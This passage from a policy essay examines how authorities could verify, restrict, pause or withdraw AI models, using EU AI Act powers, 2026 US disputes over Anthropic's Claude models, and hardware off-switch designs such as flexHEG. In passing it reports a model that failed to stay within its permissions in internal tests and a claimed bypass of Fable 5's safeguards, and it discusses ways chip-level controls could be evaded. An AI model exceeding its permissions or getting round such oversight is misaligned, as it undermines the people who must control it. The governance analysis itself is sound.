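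The log couldn't prevent a swap, and the harm might be done before anyone noticed. It also couldn't reveal conversations that Northfield never recorded, or show whether the manifest's 2% limit was sensible. A dishonest log operator might show one version to the verifier and another to users, so several organisations independent of Northfield and of each other should run copies and compare their digests.

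The browsers' power led to a dispute with governments. In 2021 the European Commission proposed revising the EU's eIDAS regulation on digital identity to require browsers to recognise certificates from authorities approved by EU member states. Supporters wanted users to see which legal entity was behind a website, and didn't think a few mostly American companies should decide alone which European authorities to trust. Hundreds of security researchers objected in an open letter in 2023. They feared that browsers would have to keep trusting an authority that had misbehaved, and that a government could use an authority it controlled to read people's encrypted traffic.

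The final 2024 law is a compromise. A browser maker may take precautionary measures against a certificate if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach, but it must notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's approved status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the measures. The preamble adds that browser makers remain free to secure connections as they think best, so the researchers seem to have won at least part of the argument.

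An AI law would have to settle the same question for the universities, newspapers and cloud companies that run their own verifiers. If the law forced them to accept every manifest with the authority's signature, they would also have to accept a lax key from a captured authority. They should be free to announce that they no longer trust a key or an auditor, as browser makers did with DigiNotar, if they publish their reasons and evidence. A court could then examine that evidence.

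## Who should have the power to restrict a model?

Suppose one of the 300 proofs in Northfield's audit fails. Anyone can confirm the failure by running the check again, but that doesn't mean Northfield broke a rule. A chip may have made an error, or somebody may have put the wrong verification key in the manifest. Before the failure counts as a breach, a person with legal authority has to look at the evidence and make a finding. If Northfield did break a rule, somebody still has to decide whether to restrict N-4. A fine may be enough if, for example, the company served one partner an outdated version for an afternoon.

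A failed proof, a finding and a restriction don't always occur together. Northfield could break the rule on an unlogged server while every proof passes. The authority may also need to restrict N-4 quickly because of a newly discovered danger, even if Northfield has proved everything the manifest requires.

### Should a failed proof restrict a model automatically?

A program could check each proof and revoke N-4's permission to run if one failed. It would act within seconds, at any hour, and treat a giant company and a start-up alike, and there would be no official to lobby. Developers would probably take the rule more seriously, as the agents in the *Institutional AI* simulations seemed to.

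But honest proofs sometimes fail. Suppose the scheme handles a million proofs a day, which would keep about 108 H100s busy at FlashProve's speed, and a fault spoils one honest proof in 100,000. On average, ten compliant replies a day would then trigger a restriction, and the chance of a day without a false alarm would be about one in 22,000. Even if Northfield only had to prove 300 replies a day, it would wrongly lose its permission about once a year.

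Letting Northfield try again would remove many of these false alarms. If a chip made an error while creating the first proof, a second proof of the same reply will almost certainly pass. A reply that N-4 could not have written will fail every time, because the proof system is sound. If the faults are independent, a compliant reply would fail twice in a row about once in 27 years, even at a million proofs a day.

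Retrying the proof doesn't help if the chip made its error while N-4 was writing the reply. The user then received a word that N-4 should not have produced, and no honest proof can show that the word came from N-4. A faulty verification key would also make every attempt fail. Someone has to examine the machine, the log and the key to tell these cases from cheating.

The authority could instead wait for, say, 30 failures in a day before automatically restricting N-4. With an average of ten random faults a day, the faults would reach that limit about once in four million days if they were independent. But they may not be, because a bad software update could make thousands of honest proofs fail in one morning. Northfield could also cheat a little without triggering the restriction. If ten of the replies in a day's sample came from an unapproved model, the total would usually stay below 30.

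Automatic restriction would also help saboteurs. A rival who corrupted Northfield's uploads could take N-4 off the market without having to persuade anyone.

A human decision-maker can recognise a software fault or a sabotaged upload, but she may also be slow or give in to pressure. If Northfield employs thousands of people in her minister's constituency, she may find reasons to wait. It therefore makes sense to automate only the steps that do little damage when they go wrong. A program can ask Northfield for a second proof, publish the failure and start a clock. It can also pause N-4 if Northfield sends neither a proof nor an explanation for seven days, because an honest company can prevent that by replying. If Northfield does reply, a person should decide whether it broke the rule and what should happen next. The manifest's entry on failure would become:

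```
on failure *:      second proof or explanation within 24 hours
                   no reply for 7 days: pause until Northfield replies
                   all other cases: the enforcer decides
```

### The European Commission's powers

In the European Union, the enforcer is the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which would include N-4 if Northfield offered it in the EU. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These are the main articles:

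| Article | What it allows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | The Commission alone enforces the rules for providers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office. | National authorities can ask it to act. |
| 89 | The AI Office monitors providers. | Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint with reasons. |
| 90 | A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. | The panel must suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" class. |
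| 91 | The Commission can request documents and information. | It must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can demand access to it, including source code. | Either the documents were insufficient or the office is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of national representatives. |
| 93 | The Commission can request steps to comply, measures to reduce a risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. | The step must be "necessary and appropriate". |
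| 94 | The provider has a right to reasons and a hearing, normally with at least ten working days to respond. | In urgent cases the hearing can come afterwards. |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. | The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and can respond to preliminary findings first. |

Article 93 of the Act uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores a request risks the fine. For a company with worldwide sales of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, far more than the fines in the Illinois audit law. The Commission holds no enforcement key, so it depends on the developer to carry out the measure.

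A case could also end without a restriction. Articles 91 to 93 provide for a "structured dialogue" with the developer before formal steps. If Northfield offered to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission could make that promise legally binding and close the case.

Northfield would normally have two months to challenge a restriction in the EU's General Court, and could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A challenge doesn't suspend the restriction, but a judge can suspend it if the matter is urgent. A full case commonly takes more than a year, and N-4 might be obsolete by then, so the request for suspension could matter more to Northfield than the final judgment.

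These safeguards are considerable, but Article 93 leaves the Commission a lot of freedom. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such test for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, and no expiry date for those measures. EU law's general requirement of proportionality would fill part of the gap. The Commission also publishes guidelines on what the Act's rules mean, so it partly writes the rules it enforces.

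### The United States and the developers themselves

The United States doesn't seem to have a federal law designed for withdrawing an unsafe AI model. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law, and nobody could use it to take a model off the market.

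Participation is also voluntary under an executive order of June 2026, which asks federal agencies to set up a framework for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026). When officials have wanted to restrict a company this year, they have used export and procurement laws.

The developer can restrict its own model faster than any government can. Northfield could switch N-4 off this afternoon without a hearing or evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it had permission to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the problem as early as OpenAI did.

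Developers should keep the power to restrict their own models, but they can't replace an outside enforcer. A company that shelves a model loses revenue and may lose customers to a competitor that takes the risk. It can also reverse the decision without explanation.

### Who switched off Claude Fable 5?

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all its customers. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, and few customers had access to it.

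The shutdown followed a narrower order from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to suspend access for foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from Americans at that scale and saw no other way to comply, so it switched off both models for everyone.

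National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes what it calls the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published four days later, and finds its legal basis novel and uncertain. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from listed countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

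The main legal doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer. The user never receives the weights or the source code. Under Commerce's 2016 rule, merely potential access to a technology is not a "release", and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. But someone who asks a model a vast number of questions can use the answers to train a copy of some of its abilities, as Anthropic has warned. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

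The government and Anthropic also disagreed about the danger. The government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He added that this sort of letter, unlike licence applications, didn't need review by other departments.

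Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find too. The company argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new models. Government testers and private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. The government doesn't seem to have published its evaluation, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

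On 26 June, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick noted Anthropic's pledge to "proactively deter and address security risks". *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) mentions a new classifier, a program that blocks attempts to exploit the model.

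A zero-knowledge scheme might have made this dispute easier to resolve. With a published fingerprint, Anthropic could have proved what Fable 5's weights produced from the disputed prompts, and a judge could have relied on the result. But the proof would not have covered safeguards outside the weights, and the judge would still have had to decide how dangerous the answers were.

The order also affected other companies that had not received an order themselves. OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route in the executive order. A request backed by such a threat is hard to challenge, because a company that complies has no formal decision to take to court.

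Members of both parties criticised the process. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy by private letter instead of through public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Anthropic says it supports a power to block unsafe models, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

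### What the courts decided about Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's other dispute with the government began as a contract negotiation. In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

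Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, answered that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. He warned that he might instead declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

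Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March the department issued formal designations under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August, concluding that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The department had earlier given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it kept negotiating a contract with the company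 after calling it a risk.

On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) and MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* describe the reasoning. The two rulings compare as follows:

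| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law was at issue? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, along with the wider bans | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What is a supply chain risk? | The risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which did not describe Anthropic | The risk that any person may "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive, which did describe Anthropic |
| Could Anthropic impose its limits on the department? | It had no access to Claude once the department was using it, and its limits were only contractual | It could train the limits into the model |
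| Did the government punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes, illegally | No, it excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, it should have had a hearing first | Yes, it got prompt notice, reasons and a chance to contest the decision |

The rulings differ on two factual questions, how much control Anthropic had and why the government acted. They don't conflict on what the laws mean, because the definitions differ. Nobody disputed that the department could buy its AI elsewhere.

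Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, for a think tank that backs the designation, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. The objection is reasonable, because an officer who doesn't know whether a system will refuse a task can't plan around it. But this is mainly an argument for choosing another supplier, and it does little to justify barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

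In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. The majority's reading could also conflict with a compliance scheme. Rule 2 in Northfield's manifest requires N-4 to refuse nearly all harmful requests. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulating it, the defence department could exclude N-4 because Northfield obeyed the safety authority.

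Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case.

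### A ladder of restrictions

An enforcer that can only withdraw a model or leave it alone will tend to do too much or too little. A law could give it smaller steps and demand stronger evidence for each larger one. The time limits here are only illustrations:

| Step | Who could order it | On what evidence | How long it lasts | How Northfield could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Any official checker, or the verifier's program | A failed or missing proof, or a credible complaint | Until Northfield answers | Ask the enforcement agency to cancel it |
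| Short pause | Two senior officials of the agency, acting together | Written reasons to expect serious harm before a hearing could take place | 7 days, then it lapses; a judge can extend it once, by 14 days | Go before a judge within 48 hours |
| Limit on use | A panel of the agency, after a hearing | A finding that a breach or a serious danger is more likely than not | Up to 6 months; renewal needs a new hearing | Appeal to a court, which must decide within 30 days |
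| Withdrawal | A court, at the agency's request | Strong evidence of a serious breach or danger that no limit on use would control | Until Northfield shows that it has fixed the problem | Appeal to a higher court, or apply again with new evidence |

The automatic pause for silence would sit beside these steps and end as soon as Northfield replied.

A query burdens Northfield little, so almost any doubt should justify one. An official could still harass the company with hundreds of queries, so the agency should be able to cancel them.

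The short pause is for emergencies, when a hearing would take too long. Its main safeguard is that it ends unless somebody extends it. The dispute over the Pentagon's designation shows why appeals aren't enough on their own. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It ruled almost seven months after the designation, even though it had sped up the case at Anthropic's request. A restriction with no end date can keep a product off the market for most of its useful life, even if the government eventually loses in court.

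Under this ladder, the order against Fable 5 would have lapsed on 19 June unless Commerce had persuaded a judge to extend it. Commerce would have had to put its evidence in writing on the first day, and Anthropic could have answered it within 48 hours. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as Commerce believed, the judge could have kept the pause in place while Anthropic fixed the problem. The agency should not be able to order another pause on the same facts, or it could renew a seven-day pause every week.

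A pause would also hurt Northfield's customers, especially any hospital or bank that had built N-4 into its systems. The authority could reduce the harm by letting Northfield return to the last approved model during the pause, provided the older model didn't have the same fault.

A limit on use might bar N-4 from security work or restrict it to vetted customers, as Commerce did when it reopened Mythos 5 to named partners. The agency should first ask Northfield whether it can carry out the limit. The order of 12 June was written as a limit on use, but it worked as a withdrawal because the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, which a short conversation beforehand might have revealed.

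Withdrawing a model can wait for a court, because a pause or a limit on use can contain the danger in the meantime. Judges know less about AI than the agency does, but they are harder for a minister to pressure and they have to hear both sides. Publicly checkable proofs would help them, because a court-appointed expert could recheck any that were disputed.

The agency that runs this process should not be one of Northfield's customers. The defence department was negotiating a contract with Anthropic when it threatened to declare the company a risk, so it could use a security power as a bargaining tool. The agency also shouldn't be the board that wrote the manifest, because the board might be reluctant to admit that a badly written rule caused a failure.

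Some evidence will be too sensitive to publish. If officials know of a working method for getting N-4 to help with a biological weapon, they can show it to a judge and to a few people at Northfield with security clearance, and publish only a summary. Officials should always write down their reasons before the order takes effect, so that nobody can invent them afterwards.

Governments can also misuse the power by not using it. If the agency finds that Northfield broke a rule but does nothing because the company has friends in government, there is no restriction to appeal. The law should therefore require the agency to publish its decision after every finding, including a decision not to act, and let competitors or members of the public ask a court to review it.

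These safeguards would achieve little if officials could avoid them by using another law. The government's position in the Pentagon dispute was stronger because it had two statutes with different definitions, and losing under one didn't prevent it from winning under the other. An AI law could make the ladder the only way to restrict a model on safety grounds. The state could still choose its own suppliers and enforce ordinary laws, such as those against fraud. National security officials would probably resist this, and they might get an exception. Any exception should at least have the same expiry dates and quick access to a judge.

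### Copies that nobody can recall

The ladder depends on Northfield controlling every copy of N-4, which it does only while the weights stay on its servers. If Northfield publishes the weights, anyone can download N-4 and run it on their own machines. Revoking N-4's permission to run would not affect those copies, because they run without checking for permission.

Many developers do publish their weights. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models in 2025, and that free programs let people run compressed versions at home. Users can also retrain their copies. The paper cites British government tests in which retraining on a few dozen examples removed a model's safeguards within minutes. The retrained weights would no longer match N-4's fingerprint, but the mismatch would be revealed only if the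 person running them agreed to prove which model they were using.

A restriction could still have some effect. The authority could order Northfield and Hugging Face to stop offering the download, forbid cloud companies from hosting the model, and fine businesses that use it in their products. These measures would reduce ordinary commercial use and perhaps keep N-4 away from people who hadn't heard of it before the order. They wouldn't stop a criminal who already had a copy or a company in a country that ignored the order.

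Gomes argues that restricting open models may increase the risk by pushing people towards informal channels and foreign providers that regulators can't see. The evidence is indirect. It includes the smuggling of chips worth at least $160 million and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using AI tools their employers had banned. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions made matters worse overall. The survey also concerns public AI tools in general, not downloaded weights.

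For open models, the most important decision comes before publication. The authority can take its time over a model that Northfield will serve from its own computers, because it can order a pause later if it was wrong. It can't correct a mistaken approval once the weights are published, so it should ask for stronger evidence before approving publication, including tests of what N-4 can do after someone has removed its safeguards. The manifest could record whether the approval covers publication. If the approval didn't, Northfield could serve N-4 to the public but would break the rule by releasing the weights.

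## Should the power to restrict be built into chips?

If the authority orders a pause, somebody at Northfield has to switch N-4 off. If nobody does, the authority can impose fines or send inspectors, but N-4 keeps running in the meantime. If the chips needed official permission to run, a pause would no longer depend on the company. But whoever controls the permission could also stop Northfield's computers before a court has heard the case.

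The most detailed design of this kind is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, an idea from the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and is the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. Nobody seems to have built a complete version.

The design adds two parts to an AI chip. The first is a guarantee processor, a small separate computer that sits between the chip and everything outside it. It can read, record and block the data and instructions that go in and out. The second is a sealed enclosure, fitted with sensors, around both the chip and the processor. If someone breaks in, the enclosure wipes the secret keys, and it can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The circuit that does this is separate from the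 guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Thousands of these chips could combine their records into one signed statement, for instance that a model took fewer than $10^{25}$ calculations to train, without revealing the exact number. They could also enforce rules, such as halting a large training run until the model passes a test. But they can't detect what people do with the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for software vulnerabilities, where the chip can't detect whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

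### How a new rule reaches the chip

The second report, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, explains how to change the rules on chips that are already in use. Suppose that Northfield's chips serve only models on an approved list, and that a court has ordered the withdrawal of N-4. Eight organisations hold update keys, and a new rule needs six signatures. An update could then work like this:

1. The enforcement agency drafts version 15 of the rules, which takes N-4 off the list, and publishes the source code with the court's order.
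2. Each signer builds the update from the source code, checks that it changes nothing else, and signs a hash of the file.
3. Northfield receives the file and the signatures. They could arrive on a memory stick, so the chips need no internet connection.
4. The guarantee processor hashes the file and checks the signatures against the eight public keys that it stores. It ignores unknown signers and counts nobody twice. It accepts the file if it finds six valid signatures and the version number is higher than the installed one.
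5. From then on, the chips refuse to run N-4.

Northfield could avoid all this by never installing the file, so version 14 needs an expiry date. If no valid update has arrived by then, the chips lock. They could instead fall back to a basic set of rules that allows only small jobs.

Expiry also means that signers who can't agree on version 15 could shut down every chip in the country, including those of companies that have never heard of N-4. If the rules required all eight signatures, a single signer could threaten a shutdown to win concessions on something else. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third report, suggests letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the old rules.

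That solution has a weakness too. After everyone has agreed on version 15, a few signers could secretly extend version 14 for a company they favour, and its chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping each signer's key in a device that will not sign two conflicting updates. A public log of extensions, like the one for manifests, would also make a secret extension harder to hide.

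### Licences that run out

An update changes the rules for everybody, but an operating licence is a signed permission for one chip. A government could therefore use licences to stop one company and leave its competitors alone. The licence has to expire, because the owner of a chip controls which messages reach it and could block an order to stop. Petrie and colleagues consider expiry the only reliable way to build a remote off switch.

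*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of twenty hardware mechanisms and describes two designs for a hardware off switch. Under "offline licensing", a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out. This resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features of a processor. The other design spreads thousands of tiny circuits across the chip. Each circuit stops a piece of essential logic when its usage allowance runs out, and a new licence tops up the allowance. Ten thousand of these circuits would need about half a percent of the transistors on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits, but no single enclosure protects them all. Ansari concludes that hardware off switches still need research and development.

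The length of the licence determines how useful it is. If Northfield's chips received three-month licences the day before the court withdrew N-4, the model could run for almost three more months. One-week licences would fit the short pause on the ladder much better. But if Northfield has 100,000 chips, somebody would have to issue 100,000 licences a week. A computer could do this easily, but its signing key would be in regular use, making it easier to steal than a key locked in a safe.

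The chip also needs a trustworthy way to measure time. Petrie and Aarne mention that if a chip counts its own working cycles instead of using a secure clock, the owner could leave some chips idle and save their permission for later.

### Approval before a training run

Several proposals would apply the same idea to the start of a training run. Northfield's chips would begin a large run only after every required party had signed its approval. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons and gives it the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative". No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would choose the signatories, how they would look after their keys, how much delay the process would add, or what should happen if one doesn't respond.

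If silence counts as a refusal, a signatory can block Northfield's research without giving a reason, and may do so by accident if the only official with the key falls ill. If silence counts as consent, someone who wants a dangerous run to go ahead only has to stop a signatory from answering, perhaps by attacking its computers.

A better rule might be to pass the decision to a named deputy after a week and to a judge after two, while the run waits. The delay would cost Northfield money, but no customer would lose a service, because the model doesn't exist yet. The same rule would work badly for N-4 itself, because its customers shouldn't lose it when an official misses a deadline.

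### Can the signers bind their successors?

In a talk two months before the reports appeared, Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, set out what he would require of such chips. Four of his conditions concern who controls them:

- The authority has no secret lever for shutting down a company's models. Every limit must follow from a disclosed policy, although the policy can include confidential test data.
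- The signers can change the policy very quickly, perhaps every ten minutes, to respond to an AI emergency.
- A quorum of signers can change the quorum, so that control can pass from one government to several without new hardware.
- An update can permanently rule out certain future policies, so that the signers can make promises that others will believe.

Licences make the first condition hard to meet, because the authority can withhold one without announcing it. Northfield would know that its chips had stopped working, but an official could blame a technical fault. The authority should therefore have to publish every refusal, with its reasons, before the old licence runs out.

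Fast enforcement also has drawbacks. A company could escape an emergency rule by disconnecting its chips, so chips that must apply a rule within ten minutes would also have to stop after ten minutes without a message. They would need about 52,600 messages a year, and if one in 10,000 arrived late, each data centre would stop about five times a year. A committee can't meet every ten minutes, so automatic systems would have to sign the messages using keys that are always online. As with verification keys, it seems wiser to allow fast action only for temporary pauses.

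The last two conditions are in tension. If a minister pressured six of the eight signers, they could approve an update that lowers the quorum from six signatures to one, the minister's. He could then rewrite the rules alone, even if all eight signers changed their minds the next day. The power to rule out future policies looks like the remedy, since an earlier update could have permanently banned any quorum below six.

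But the six signers could also use that power to permanently rule out any change in their own membership, or any future limit on Northfield's models. An irreversible promise is valuable if honest people make it first, but a captured quorum could do great harm with one. The safest approach is probably to fix a short list of permanent limits when the chips are made, after public debate, and not let later signers add to it.

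In the first report, which Dalrymple co-wrote, Petrie and colleagues conclude that restricting the content of future updates is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. Somebody would have to define a term like "backdoor" precisely enough for a program to recognise one. The program enforcing that definition would have to be correct from the start, because nobody could update it later. There would also be little guarantee that the people with power over the rules would agree to limit that power.

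A program can easily check that an update keeps the quorum at six or more, or that no pause lasts longer than seven days. A ban on rules that single out one developer would be much harder to express and enforce in code. If N-4 were the only large model with 61 layers, a rule against 61-layer models would ban it without naming it. Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about states, which could agree to slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival.

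They also describe a simple permanent limit, a ratchet that only lets the rules become looser. Optional updates could achieve this, because owners would install only the ones that gave them more freedom. Unless the first rules were very strict, the ratchet would be of little use to a safety authority, which could never tighten the rules in response to a new danger or force anyone to fix a security flaw.

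### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Most of these problems arise because the chips can block computations. A flexHEG chip could instead be limited to reporting what it has done, which would give an authority very different powers.

| | Chip that only reports | Chip that can also refuse |
|---|---|---|
| If Northfield keeps running N-4 after its withdrawal | Northfield can't honestly prove that it has stopped | The chip stops running N-4 |
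| What the enclosure must do | Show inspectors that somebody has opened it | Disable the chip before an intruder can get round the rules |
| What a captured authority could do | Demand reports, then use its ordinary legal powers | Stop a company's chips before a court hears the case |
| What a software fault could do | Make reports wrong or missing | Halt lawful services |

The two kinds of chip need different enclosures because their owners would have different reasons to break in. With a reporting chip, cheating works only if nobody notices, so visible signs of tampering are enough to deter most owners. An owner willing to defy the law openly could break into a refusing chip and continue the work it had blocked. A refusing chip therefore has to destroy itself when it detects tampering, and a false alarm could ruin expensive hardware.

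Aarne and Petrie argue that reporting alone would not significantly increase a government's ability to abuse its power. The chip gives officials no new way to stop anyone, and the user knows what each report contains and can decline to provide it, for instance if the demand is illegal. A government intent on surveillance also has easier methods already.

The argument is mostly convincing, though the freedom to decline may mean little in practice. If the law required reports to do business, Northfield could refuse only by closing down. A government could also demand far more information than it needs. Still, the authority would have to issue an order before it could restrict N-4, and Northfield could challenge the order in court while the chips kept working. Chips that enforced restrictions automatically would stop the model before Northfield could challenge the decision.

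If a government does want to build restrictions into chips, Aarne and Petrie propose several limits. Only specialised AI chips should have these restrictions, never people's phones or laptops. Governments should use them only against genuine threats to international security and should write protections into national law, or even the constitution. They also suggest that chips accept a licence from any one of several governments, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused.

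A single country could adapt that last idea. Northfield's chips could accept a licence from the agency, a court or an independent ombudsman. The agency then couldn't stop N-4 by doing nothing, because Northfield could go to the court for a licence. But one lenient or corrupt issuer could keep a dangerous model running.

The chips could also permanently guarantee some uses, such as small jobs or running a model that the authority has already approved. Customers could then be sure of still having an older model during a pause. But Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could force owners to fix a security flaw in this permanent part. The approved model might also turn out to be dangerous years later, and the authority could not withdraw its permission.

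The order against foreign users of Claude Fable 5 shows how imprecise this power could be. A chip can't detect a user's nationality, so withholding licences would have cut off Americans too, as Anthropic's shutdown did. The main difference is that Anthropic would have had no chance to object first.

The least troubling use of this power might be against stolen or missing chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest denying them licences so that a government can't move chips to a secret data centre and claim to have lost them. A national law could start with chips that their registered owner has reported missing, and require the owner's signature as well as the agency's to deny a licence. An official then couldn't harass Northfield by declaring its chips lost.

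### The case against a shut-off function

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, has opposed remote shut-off functions. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Chinese regulators had just summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Reber denied that Nvidia's chips had any such functions and argued that they never should, because a built-in control would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and it would damage trust in American technology.

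He cited the Clipper chip, which the American government proposed in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each have held half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found that the chip's safeguard relied on a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try about 65,000 values, find a false one that passed, and encrypt calls that the government couldn't read. The project failed within a few years.

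Many security researchers oppose official access to encrypted messages for related reasons. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued that such access makes systems more complex, which creates more vulnerabilities, and that it concentrates valuable keys in places that attackers will target. Both points also apply to licences for chips.

Supporters of flexHEG answer some of these objections. The design would be open source and every owner would know about the expiry date, so it would not be a secret backdoor. Requiring several signatures would prevent any single official or stolen key from disabling the chips. Chip makers already hold powerful keys, because many devices accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware alone might make some existing AI chips require regular authorisation. Nvidia's signing keys may therefore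 be an attractive target even without flexHEG, although the chips' owner would still have to install the firmware.

These replies address secrecy better than accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. A bad flexHEG update could have a similar effect on AI services, and six signatures wouldn't help if all six signers missed the fault. The authority could reduce the risk by sending each update to a few chips first and giving the rest different expiry dates, but that would slow the emergency response that Dalrymple wants.

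The political objection may be even harder to answer. Ansari observes that many states would not accept a remote switch that another country controls. Proposals to share control of the switch among several countries exist only in outline.

For N-4, the case for chips that report is much stronger than for chips that refuse. Reporting chips would show what the machines in a data centre have been doing, which would help fill a gap that proofs leave. Their failures would also be easier to fix than those of refusing chips. Refusing chips would add most when a company defied a court order, but fines, inspectors and orders to Northfield's electricity and network suppliers could deal with most such cases.

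### What Congress is considering

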